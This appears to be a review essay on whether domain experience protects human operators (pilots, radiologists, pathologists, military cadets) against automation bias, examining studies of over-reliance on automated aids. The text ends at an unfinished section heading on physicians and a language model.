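# Does Domain Experience Protect Operators Against Automation Bias?

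## What automation bias is and what counts as experience

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated output in place of one's own checking, which leads to errors when the output is wrong. Research on it began in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s and has since spread to medicine, drone control and everyday work with AI systems. The problem matters most where an organisation counts on a human supervisor to catch a machine's mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much the supervisor's experience in the work helps.

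A decision aid is an automated system that gives a person an alarm, a label or a recommendation but leaves the decision to that person. For example, a novice and a former pilot might supervise the same unmanned aircraft on alternate shifts, using software that finds vehicles in the aircraft's video and labels each one civilian or military. The operator on shift sees both the video and the labels, and decides what to report. One day, the software might label a civilian truck as military.

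An operator who reports the truck as a target because of that label makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong automated advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, as when an armoured vehicle drives past, the aid gives no alert and the operator never looks. Both are forms of over-reliance, which means accepting automated output that is wrong. The former pilot would show under-reliance, which means rejecting correct output, if she was still annoyed about the truck an hour later and dismissed a correct label on a missile launcher.

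Complacency means checking a system less than its reliability warrants, whether or not an error results. A complacent operator may make no errors for weeks because the aid happens to be right each time.

The vocabulary varies between authors. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for neglect of it, and named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. "Dependence" means following an automated system, whether or not doing so is right. Experimenters sometimes split it into "compliance", which is agreeing when the aid raises an alarm, and "reliance", which is agreeing when the aid reports nothing.

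### From the cockpit to current AI

The concept developed around NASA's Ames Research Center. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described flight computers that diagnosed malfunctions and recommended decisions as well as flying the aircraft. In a cockpit study, the team had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer screens, fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. The team used "automation bias" to mean the errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Because the participants were pilots, the concept never applied only to beginners.

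In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes a similar task she gave to 80 undergraduates. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention, while watching gauges and a map for events that called for a button press. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid that announced the events and recommended a response, but it gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka had told the students with the aid that it could miss events and that their other instruments were always accurate.

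In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed that attention explains why people stop checking instruments they know to be accurate. Their account links complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate subjects. Complacency arises when a person has several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The drone operator has a route to watch, messages to answer and a label that is nearly always right, so checking the raw video is the easiest task to drop. Skipping it usually does no harm, so nothing corrects the habit. When the aid does fail, the operator lacks the information that would have exposed the failure, and makes an omission error if an alert is missing or a commission error if a label is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey report complacency in experts as well as in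 beginners.

Skitka's results mostly fit this account, but if the students had simply moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, and she found no significant difference. A person can also look at the contrary evidence and still discount it in favour of the automated output. Skitka ran further studies to find out whether commission errors come from this or from a failure to look at all. A pilot's habit of scanning instruments might guard against not looking, but it would help much less against discounting, where the operator needs knowledge such as what a military truck looks like from above.

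The term now covers AI systems too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review, defines automation bias as over-relying on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It cites evidence from medical diagnosis and from an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when the correction took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Neither factor is a lack of domain knowledge, and either could affect an expert as easily as anyone else. The report also cites a study in which a chatbot's writing suggestions shifted people's opinions. Calling this automation bias stretches the concept a good deal, because an opinion on a contested question has no correct answer to check it against.

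### Kinds of experience

"Experienced" can mean several things, and the former pilot may be experienced in some senses but not others. Task experience is practice at the task that the automation supports, here telling vehicles apart in aerial video. She may have none, while an image analyst who did the job by hand for five years has plenty. The pilot does have related-domain experience, which is practice in a different job that shares some knowledge or skills with the task. She knows how aircraft move and how height and angle change the view of the ground. She also has automation experience, which is time spent working with automated systems on any task. She may have learned from years of using an autopilot how automation fails, or that it hardly ever does.

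Experiments can recruit participants in ways that mix these kinds of experience. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had single operators supervise four simulated unmanned aircraft on a mission against air defences. At the highest level of automation, the software armed and fired weapons by itself, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Operators showed evidence of automation bias at this level. Cummings and Mitchell had recruited the 12 participants for drone, military or pilot experience, which can include every kind of experience at once. Participants ranged from students to active-duty personnel, with an average age of 26, and all received 90 to 120 minutes of training on the simulator. The study found that people with some relevant background can show automation bias, but it didn't establish whether novices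 would have done worse or which part of the background would have made the difference.

Years on the job are easy to ask about but are a poor proxy for skill. Practice improves judgement when people find out about their mistakes, and in many jobs they don't. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, point out that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment performs. Similarly, an operator who labels trucks in images but never learns which labels were wrong could do so for a decade without improving.

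Even so, years of experience may well build confidence. Wolczynski and colleagues distinguish people's perception of their own expertise from their credentials, and they argue from earlier research that feeling competent is the main reason people decline advice. In their experiment on personal finance decisions, people who rated their own expertise highly accepted less AI advice as the session went on. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so bad advice cannot explain the drop.

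Time spent using an aid can even reduce skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. It is therefore safer for a study of experience to test each person on the task without the aid and to treat years of service as a separate variable.

### The two acceptance rates

Any comparison of novices with experienced people needs to measure separately how often each group accepts wrong advice and how often it accepts right advice. Counting agreement alone is not enough. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, that agreement with an AI system does not show whether the person was right to agree.

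Two operators can agree with an aid equally often but differ widely in accuracy. Suppose the aid labels 100 vehicles and gets 90 right, and the pilot and the novice each agree with it 85 times. The pilot accepts 84 of the right labels and one of the ten wrong ones, while the novice accepts 75 of the right labels and all ten wrong ones. The pilot therefore identifies 93 vehicles correctly and the novice 75.

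Skitka's study of undergraduates provides real figures for both rates. The aid gave six wrong directives, each contradicted by the other instruments, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, or about 65%. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students responded correctly 83.03 times on average, or about 94%. Their calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and its actual reliability, erred toward distrust, since they estimated the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was 94%. People have reasons other than trust to follow a system, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among them.

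The second rate matters because the aid improved performance. Students with it handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those without. Someone who ignored the aid would never follow wrong advice but would lose that gain. An experienced group that accepts less wrong advice than novices may also accept less right advice. Its members could have better discrimination (the ability to tell right automated output from wrong), or they could be more cautious, with a lower threshold (the amount of doubt a person needs before overriding the automation). Separating skill from caution requires a calculation that uses both rates.

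Even the pair of rates can mislead, because people would sometimes have given the same answer without the aid. Students without it got 71.85 of those same 88 events right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a finer scoring for experiments in which people answer both before and after seeing the advice. When a person starts with the right answer and gets wrong advice, switching is over-reliance and keeping the answer is correct self-reliance. When a person starts with a wrong answer and gets right advice, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the answer is incorrect self-reliance.

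A novice may mistake the truck for a military vehicle before any label appears. The simple rate counts him as accepting wrong advice, but the finer scoring does not count him as over-relying, because the aid didn't change his answer. The simple rate can therefore count a novice's lack of skill as automation bias, which will tend to make experience look more protective than it is. However, the finer scoring requires people to study the video and commit to an answer before they see the label, and a live operator may do neither.

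### Comparing groups that chance did not assign

Even if the pilots do better on both rates, that doesn't show that flying experience made the difference. Random assignment would make the groups alike on average in everything else, but researchers can't randomly give half the volunteers ten years in a cockpit. Pilots are likely to be older than student volunteers. Air forces select them for aptitude, and the ones who struggle tend to leave. Instructors may have drilled them in cross-checking instruments, which a novice could learn in an afternoon. Pilots may also care more about the result because they have a professional reputation to protect, while Skitka's undergraduates took part to meet a course requirement.

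Motivation alone could explain much of the difference in automation bias between experts and non-experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) sorts experiments by whether they found automation bias. Five that found it used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, on tasks in which the workers had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Four studies found no automation bias, and all four had domain experts doing a task that fitted their own work. The survey attributes the difference to incentives, because crowd workers try to get through many tasks as fast as possible. That may be right, but expertise and the realism of the task changed along with the incentive, so these studies cannot show which of them mattered. Two more studies found automation bias in domain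 experts doing a task that was not part of their work. Expertise may protect people only on tasks from their own work, or people may try harder at their own jobs.

Researchers can narrow the gap by giving both groups the same training and pay, matching them on age, and having everyone do the task with and without the aid, so that each group serves as its own baseline. They can also randomly assign novices to more or less practice, but their experience will then differ by weeks rather than by whole careers. None of these methods removes the effect of who chose to become a pilot. Evidence on experienced people is also scarce. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

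Researchers disagree about what the evidence shows. Some hold that experience protects operators. This fits the theory of technology dominance, which, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) summarises it, predicts that people with limited task experience will over-rely more. Others hold that experience protects little, because over-reliance comes from how people divide their attention and experts have the same limits. Still others hold that experience mainly makes people more cautious, so that they accept less advice, whether it is right or wrong.

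## The view that experience protects

The argument that experience protects operators rests on what they can do without the aid. Suppose an image analyst with five years' experience sees a truck cross a bridge in drone video. She has seen thousands of trucks, so she takes this one for civilian before she reads the aid's label. The label reads "military", and she notices the conflict. She knows that the shape of the cab will settle it, so she replays two seconds of video to check. The cab is civilian, and she trusts her own reading enough to override the label.

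A novice could go wrong at any of these steps. If he has no idea what the truck is, he has nothing to compare the label with, so he accepts it. If he has a hunch, he may not know which detail would test it. Even if he sees that the cab is civilian, he may still trust the software over his own judgment.

In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) calls the analyst's way of working "calibrated reliance". The clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. At the other extreme, the clinician anchors on the output and settles disagreements by deferring to the system. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a scale, not as observed types of clinician, and nobody has shown that patients do better with clinicians at one end than at the other.

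Some evidence supports the separate parts of this view. Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. An operator who doesn't know what a military truck's cab looks like can't recognize one by thinking harder, so years of looking at trucks could help him where a warning about automation bias might not.

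*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* also reports that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view, and can use it more appropriately when they form the view first. It adds that experts usually form an opinion from the raw data. This supports the case for experience, but it also suggests that the protection is easily lost. If the drone software draws its label over the truck the moment the truck appears, the analyst may never form an independent answer. And if the software required a novice to answer first, he would get part of the benefit without any experience.

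*Stuck on Suggestions* cites 1992 work by Lee and Moray that found a trade-off between trust in automation and self-confidence, in which people who trust the system more than themselves tend to go along with it. It also cites a 2005 study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision aid disagreed. This is evidence that experience protects only if the experienced physicians kept their diagnoses when the aid was wrong. Testing that requires giving people advice that is known to be wrong.

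### More and less experienced members of one profession

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists with different levels of experience. Comparing people within one profession removes many of the differences that would separate, say, pilots from students. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images in which a higher number generally means more suspicion of cancer. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten mammograms were for training, and their suggestions were all correct. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the other 40.

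| Radiologists | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

The bias score measures how much readers followed suggestions that put the category too high. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America, which published the study. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of experience.

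These figures are good evidence that extensive experience protects readers. On the 12 mammograms with misleading suggestions, the very experienced readers got about five and a half right on average, and the inexperienced readers fewer than two and a half. The very experienced readers also did slightly better than the others when the suggestion was right. Chance differences between readers are an unlikely explanation, because a rough calculation from the published standard deviations shows that the gap between the very and moderately experienced groups is nearly four times its standard error.

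The same figures show that the protection was limited. Radiologists with 15 years of practice got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, even though they had trained to rate that sort of image. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, so readers had plenty of chances to notice that the system was unreliable. Thomas Dratsch, the lead author, told RSNA that he had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced readers in particular, and was surprised by their effect on highly experienced ones.

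The results for the moderately experienced readers also fit the view poorly. They resisted suggestions that were too high better than the inexperienced readers did, but their overall accuracy on misleading cases was only five points higher. If each year of practice added some protection, their accuracy should have been roughly midway between the other two groups'. Protection may take a very long time to build up, or the five very experienced readers may have been unusual. The second explanation is plausible with such a small group, especially if weaker readers tend to leave the job.

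The experiment also had no unaided condition, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. The very experienced readers may just be better at reading mammograms and would then have beaten the others on those 12 cases even without suggestions. The similar scores on the other cases don't rule this out, since correct suggestions could have raised weaker readers to the same level. A supporter of the view can reply that this skill is what is supposed to protect people, which is fair if the aim is only to reduce errors.

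One possible reason so much experience helped so little with more than half of the misleading cases is that the readers never formed the independent answer on which the mechanism depends. Both experienced and inexperienced readers got faster as the experiment went on. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a different experiment, in which readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. The researchers also measured where the readers looked, and found that they looked at those cases less often and for less time. A radiologist who barely looks at an image has no independent answer to compare with the AI's, however many years she has worked.

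Pathologists, who examine tissue samples, provide a second comparison within one profession. For *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this alone, and then again at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI system. More than half of them had over 15 years of experience. The researchers scored each person's dependence on the AI for each image as

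|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at 20%, sees the AI's 40% and ends at 30% scores 0.5. Ignoring the AI gives 0, and adopting its figure gives 1.

More experienced pathologists depended on the AI less. Across four experience bands (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15), each step up was associated with a dependence score about 0.06 lower (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). The difference between the lowest and highest bands was therefore about 0.18, against an average score of 0.51. Pathologists who had felt more confident when working alone also depended on the AI slightly less, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Those who felt more confident while using the AI depended on it more. Confidence therefore seems to help only when it comes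 from the pathologist's own reading, and may increase dependence when it comes from having the AI there.

The result for experience should not be read as a result about automation bias, because the score does not distinguish good advice from bad. *Stuck on Suggestions* warns that experienced practitioners may underuse accurate advice. The score also counts movement in either direction. If the person who started at 20% had ended at 10%, moving away from the AI's 40%, the score would still be 0.25. The two estimates were two weeks apart, so people's answers would have drifted a little even without AI. If less experienced pathologists give less consistent estimates, this drift would make them look more dependent on the AI than they are. Only two of the 28 participants had less than five years of experience.

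A supplementary analysis looks more encouraging. The researchers split the cases by whether the AI or the pathologist's first estimate was closer to the truth, then calculated how much weight each had in the final estimate. When the AI was closer, its estimate had a weight of 0.74 and the pathologist's first estimate 0.26. When the AI was further away, the weights were 0.30 and 0.64. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if pathologists could tell when the AI was more accurate than they were.

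However, some of that difference is probably a statistical artefact. The AI tends to be closer to the truth than the pathologist when the pathologist's first estimate was badly off. A second attempt at the same image would tend to land nearer the truth anyway, and so nearer the AI. There was also no novice group for comparison, and novices might have done just as well or much worse.

Even these experts sometimes gave up right answers for wrong ones. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, a pathologist switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after incorrect AI advice. In 29 assessments, a pathologist switched from a wrong answer to a correct one after correct advice. On this measure, the experts lost slightly more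 correct answers than they gained, although the AI reduced their average error in estimating the percentage.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, which raised the average dependence score from 0.48 to 0.54. Experts abandoned 19 right answers in each condition, but the resulting errors were larger with the countdown. Checking a disputed image takes time, so experts who are rushed lose some of the advantage of knowing what to check.

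### Trained cadets and the public

Neither medical study included people from outside the profession. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) did, comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The public's answers came from an earlier survey in nine countries.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had a time limit of seven or ten seconds, and the aircraft was partly hidden. In most of these rounds they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right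 or wrong. Because everyone had to answer before seeing any advice, the experiment mainly tests what people do once they notice a disagreement.

Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the public got 52%. Each round had only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, and the public as a group had almost no skill at the task. Under this mechanism, people with little skill should defer to the aid more easily, and they did. Kahn and colleagues looked at the five easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. The public switched to a wrong AI answer in 143 of 1,592 rounds with AI advice (9.0%), while cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9%).

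Those rates are low partly because the AI's advice was right in about half of these rounds. Kahn and colleagues also ran a logistic regression on only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, trust in AI, background in AI and practice accuracy. The predicted rates of following wrong advice were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets. The coefficient for being a cadet was −0.937, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.39 (e^−0.937). A cadet's odds of following wrong advice were therefore about 39% of those of an otherwise similar member of the public. The standard error of 0.371 gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.19 to 0.81, so the true advantage could be large or fairly modest.

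The gap between cadets and the public may also be larger than these figures suggest. With two options, wrong advice can lead people astray only if their first answer was right. Kahn and colleagues describe their count of 1,592 as covering AI advice that contradicted the first answer, but it seems to include advice that agreed as well. With AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 702 people playing five easy rounds would see about 1,560 pieces of AI advice in total, which is close to the reported count. If people's first answers were about as accurate as in practice, wrong advice contradicted the public about 52% of the time and cadets about 77% of the time. Dividing the predicted rates by these shares gives about 35% for the public and 11% for cadets. This estimate is rough because the timed rounds were harder than the practice.

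Algorithm aversion here means rejecting right advice from an AI. Cadets did so in 44.4% of the rounds and the public in 45.1%, with no significant difference. Right advice appeared in only about half of the rounds, so these figures imply that both groups rejected about nine in ten pieces of right advice. Many of these "rejections" must come from people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The figures therefore can't show how willing either group was to accept a correction, or that the cadets' resistance to wrong advice had no downside. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer, and cadets changed their answers less often in general.

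Kahn and colleagues put more weight on how the groups reacted to a description of the adviser. The AI or analyst was described as either having "extensive testing and training" or still undergoing both. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with an untested one, while the public hardly distinguished between them (11.7% and 11.4%). It is sensible for officers to consider how well a system has been tested, but in this experiment that couldn't help anyone spot a wrong answer, because the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other one.

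One objection to using this study as evidence about experience is that cadets are not experienced operators. Their average age was under 23, and they were taking a compulsory introductory course in international relations. They had completed basic military training but had not spent years identifying aircraft. The study shows a difference between people the army selected and trained and people it didn't. Career officers might do better than the cadets, or they might have picked up bad habits.

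The other objection is that the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. ChatGPT came out between the two, and by 2025 a student could easily have noticed a chatbot making a confident mistake. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. But they accept that some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background come from greater exposure since 2022. The regression adjusts for those scores, but it can't separate the effect of the year from the effect of being a cadet, because the two groups answered in different years. It also doesn't adjust for country, and all the cadets attended one American institution.

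In the regression, practice accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people followed wrong advice. If a good independent answer protects people, those who were better at the task should have resisted more. The explanation may simply be that five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The way of counting could also hide an effect, because people who were usually right had more correct first answers for wrong advice to overturn, which would offset any extra resistance. Either way, the study shows that cadets followed wrong advice less often, but it doesn't show that their skill at the task was the reason.

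### Knowledge or effort

The public's score in the practice rounds points to a different explanation. Participants from the public had unlimited time, an unobscured picture, only three features to look for and feedback after every answer, yet they did little better than chance. Some may have found the task confusing, but most university-educated people under 26 could probably match a tail shape if they tried, so many were probably clicking through. If so, cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they cared more about getting the answer right, and people who care will also do better in the practice rounds.

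The cadets' reward was only 0.1% of the points in their course, but the course director invited them to take part. They also had a professional reason to take the exercise seriously, since they may one day use such systems in combat. Kahn and colleagues give this as one reason to expect less automation bias among cadets, so their argument includes incentives as well as training.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, which also favours incentives as the explanation, describes three more studies that found automation bias among experts whose task matched their real jobs, but with much weaker evidence than in the other studies. Including the four expert studies that found none, seven studies of experts doing such tasks found weak or no evidence of automation bias. Both the protective view and the incentive explanation predict this pattern.

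Task difficulty further complicates the comparison. The survey notes that most studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, and that such tasks may encourage dependence because they are harder. The evidence is also limited, since only 12 of the 41 papers it covers tested the experts the system was meant for.

The mammography experiment helps test the incentive explanation. All 27 participants were radiologists, so the haste of crowd workers can't explain why the five most experienced did more than 25 percentage points better on misleading cases. Senior radiologists might care more about their results than junior ones, but only a very large difference in effort would produce a gap of that size.

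Dratsch and colleagues found far more automation bias than the survey's pattern would suggest for experts doing familiar work, possibly because no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias. If so, the same radiologists might have been more careful in the clinic, and some of the apparent effect of expertise in other studies may be an effect of responsibility.

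How far effort can replace experience depends on how hard the output is to check. Anyone can compare a visible wing tip with a picture in a guide, so a motivated novice might match the cadets after a few minutes. But an untrained person could study a mammogram for an hour and still not know whether the suggested category is right. The incentive explanation is therefore a serious alternative for the West Point result and most experiments with crowd workers, but a much weaker one for radiology. None of these studies tested it directly by paying novices well for accuracy and measuring how much of the gap remained. Such payments might well close the gap for aircraft silhouettes, but most of it would probably remain for mammograms.

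## The view that experience gives little protection

People who doubt that experience protects operators think over-reliance happens mainly because people stop checking, and that an aid which is nearly always right gives experts and beginners equal reason to stop. An analyst may know exactly what a civilian cab looks like, but this won't help her if she reads the label "military" and reports the truck without looking at the cab. On this view, experience improves the quality of each check without making checks more frequent. The early evidence for it came from professional pilots, who knew their instruments well and still followed bad advice.

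### Pilots and students with automated aids

In a 1992 simulator study, Kathleen Mosier's group had pilots respond to an engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the wrong engine, although other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots followed the advice, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

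Three-quarters of the pilots with the traditional checklist avoided the mistake, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the errors pilots made with the automated one. Even if every novice had followed the bad advice, the pilots' experience would have prevented at most a quarter of the errors. That limit applies only to this scenario, because experimenters decide how convincing a false warning is, and a convincing enough one will fool nearly everyone. Simulator studies with professional pilots also tend to be small, so the true error rate could be well above or below 75%.

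Mosier and colleagues later tested whether people use automation more carefully when they feel accountable for how they use it. They ran two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, in which participants did simulated flight tasks with automated aids. In both experiments, participants who felt accountable were more likely to check that the automation was working correctly, and they made significantly fewer errors.

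The result suggests that pilots and students make mistakes in similar ways. If professional training had made checking automatic, a pilot's sense of accountability should have made little difference to how much they checked. The result doesn't prove that accountability caused the checking, since a conscientious person may both feel more accountable and check more.

In Skitka's laboratory task, undergraduates with an automated aid followed about 65% of its wrong directives, and only one student followed none of them. They also often missed events that the aid failed to announce, which students without the aid rarely missed. The task required very little knowledge, so ignorance can't explain the errors and more expertise would have added little. Everyone with the aid remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate. They also said they had tried as hard as the other students, though people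 may not be good judges of their own effort.

Comparing the students' 65% with the pilots' 75% can't show that experience makes no difference, because the two tasks have almost nothing in common. The pilots faced a simulated emergency with a single important decision, while the students responded to a long series of routine events. Either rate could have been much higher or lower if the experimenters had designed the task differently. A fair comparison would need pilots and students to do the same task with the same aid.

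Jovchevski and colleagues report that a 1998 study by Mosier's group found experienced pilots more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This finding fits the protective view least well. Jovchevski and colleagues use it to caution against generalising from the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which less experienced radiologists were easier to mislead.

The 1998 finding does not show that flying hours cause omission errors. More experienced pilots are usually older and may have spent more time with automation that worked without trouble. Even the less experienced participants were trained pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, so we can't infer from the finding whether someone with no flying experience would have missed more or fewer problems.

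Pilots do not necessarily become more willing to use automation as they gain experience. In *Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation*, Riley (1995) examines how pilots decide whether to use automation and warns designers about under-reliance as well as over-reliance. A pilot who refuses to use one automatic function because she dislikes it could still fail to notice when another stops working.

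The results for pilots and radiologists may both be right, because they concern different errors. The radiologists could compare a wrong suggestion with the image, while the pilots who made omission errors had no message to question. Experience might help people judge advice they can see, but help them much less to notice a problem the automation hasn't flagged.

### When knowledge goes unused

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between "weak" automation bias, in which a person follows the automation without consulting available evidence against it, and "strong" automation bias, in which the person knows about that evidence and follows the automation anyway. The names describe how far the person defers to the automation, and weak automation bias can still do a great deal of damage.

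If the drone analyst shows weak automation bias, she reports the truck without replaying the video. Her five years of looking at trucks don't help, because she never sees the detail she would have recognised. A novice who skipped the video would make the same error. Her experience also doesn't help if she glances at the cab but takes nothing in because she has already accepted the label.

If an experienced operator shows strong automation bias, she replays the video and sees a civilian cab, but assumes that the software has detected something she missed. Her experience could help here by giving her good grounds for trusting her own reading, whereas a novice might reasonably doubt his. The argument that experience gives little protection is therefore stronger when people fail to look than when they look and then defer to the software.

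Omission errors usually involve a failure to look. A wrong label at least draws the analyst's attention to the truck, and might surprise her enough to make her check. If the software fails to detect an armoured vehicle, nothing on the screen prompts her to look for it, so her ability to recognise armoured vehicles only helps if she is already watching that part of the video.

The effort required to check also affects which kind of error people make. Jovchevski and colleagues describe early work by Skitka's group in which all the relevant information was easy to see. People who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow recommendations that contradicted this information. In a later study, the group found that this belief was only weakly related to commission errors. Skitka's group argued that when information is harder to obtain, vigilance and effort matter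 much more than that belief.

If that is right, how much experience helps depends partly on the display's design. If the drone software shows a clear picture of the truck beside each label, an analyst who trusts her own judgement can overrule a bad label with almost no effort. If she has to open another window, find the right moment in the video and replay it, her confidence helps only when she makes that effort. Novices and experts may be about equally unwilling to do so a hundred times a shift.

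People sometimes follow a system even when they know it is unreliable. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. The operators may have had very little time to check the classification, and these accidents are a poor basis for estimating how often trained operators make such errors.

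Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error isn't automation bias if the operator had an unreasonable workload. By that definition, an expert who had no time to look at the video wasn't biased, and her error isn't evidence about whether experts are prone to automation bias. But her error still matters to anyone who was counting on her to catch the mistake. Experience that helps only when operators have enough time gives little protection in a job where they rarely do.

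Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency by competition between tasks. However, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks too, including looking for cancer in scans and interpreting electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The problem therefore extends to specialists who are doing only one task, and divided attention can't be the whole explanation. People may check less simply because checking is tiring and the answer on the screen is usually right.

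### Practice, training and a second crew member

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate complacency. Their evidence on automation bias included the cockpit and student studies. The review's conclusion is narrower than the claim that experience makes no difference, although people often read it that way.

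Simple practice, meaning more time on the task, might not help when the aid is reliable. Suppose that 6% of the drone software's labels are wrong, and that an operator checks ten of them at random during a shift. The chance that she finds no errors is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%, so more often than not she will learn from the shift that checking was a waste of time. Further shifts will give her much more practice at using the software than at catching its errors.

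Ten years of analysing images without an aid is very different from extra sessions with an automated system. The analyst has had to identify every vehicle herself, and she may have found out later when she was wrong. The extra sessions didn't remove complacency, but this doesn't show that unaided experience would also fail to.

The review also describes causes of automation bias that lie outside the operator. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey found that bias tends to be greater when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis. Bias also tends to be greater when the system doesn't show users how confident it is in each case. Time limits, workload and shared responsibility matter too. An expert and a novice using the same drone software would face most of these conditions equally. But the review also lists individual differences as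 a factor, so experience could still matter.

Training specifically about automation bias works better than simple practice for at least some errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and varied their instruction. The training about this bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The review's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias is therefore too pessimistic about commission errors.

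We should expect this difference if omission errors happen because operators don't look. Someone who has learned that automated directives can be wrong has a reason to check the next directive. But they can't know from this when to check for a problem the system hasn't announced. They would have to check all the time, which is the work the automation was supposed to save.

Experienced operators may have learned the same lesson from their own work, and so resist wrong advice without being any better at noticing missing alerts. That would fit both the result for radiologists and the 1998 result for pilots. It is a guess, because the two studies differed in nearly every other way and neither tested whether experience affects the two kinds of error differently on the same task.

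Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation had failed to report and to follow directives that contradicted other information. Both people can leave the checking to the aid, or each can assume the other is doing it. An organisation that pairs a novice with an experienced operator should not assume the experienced one will catch what the novice misses.

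### Physicians and a language model

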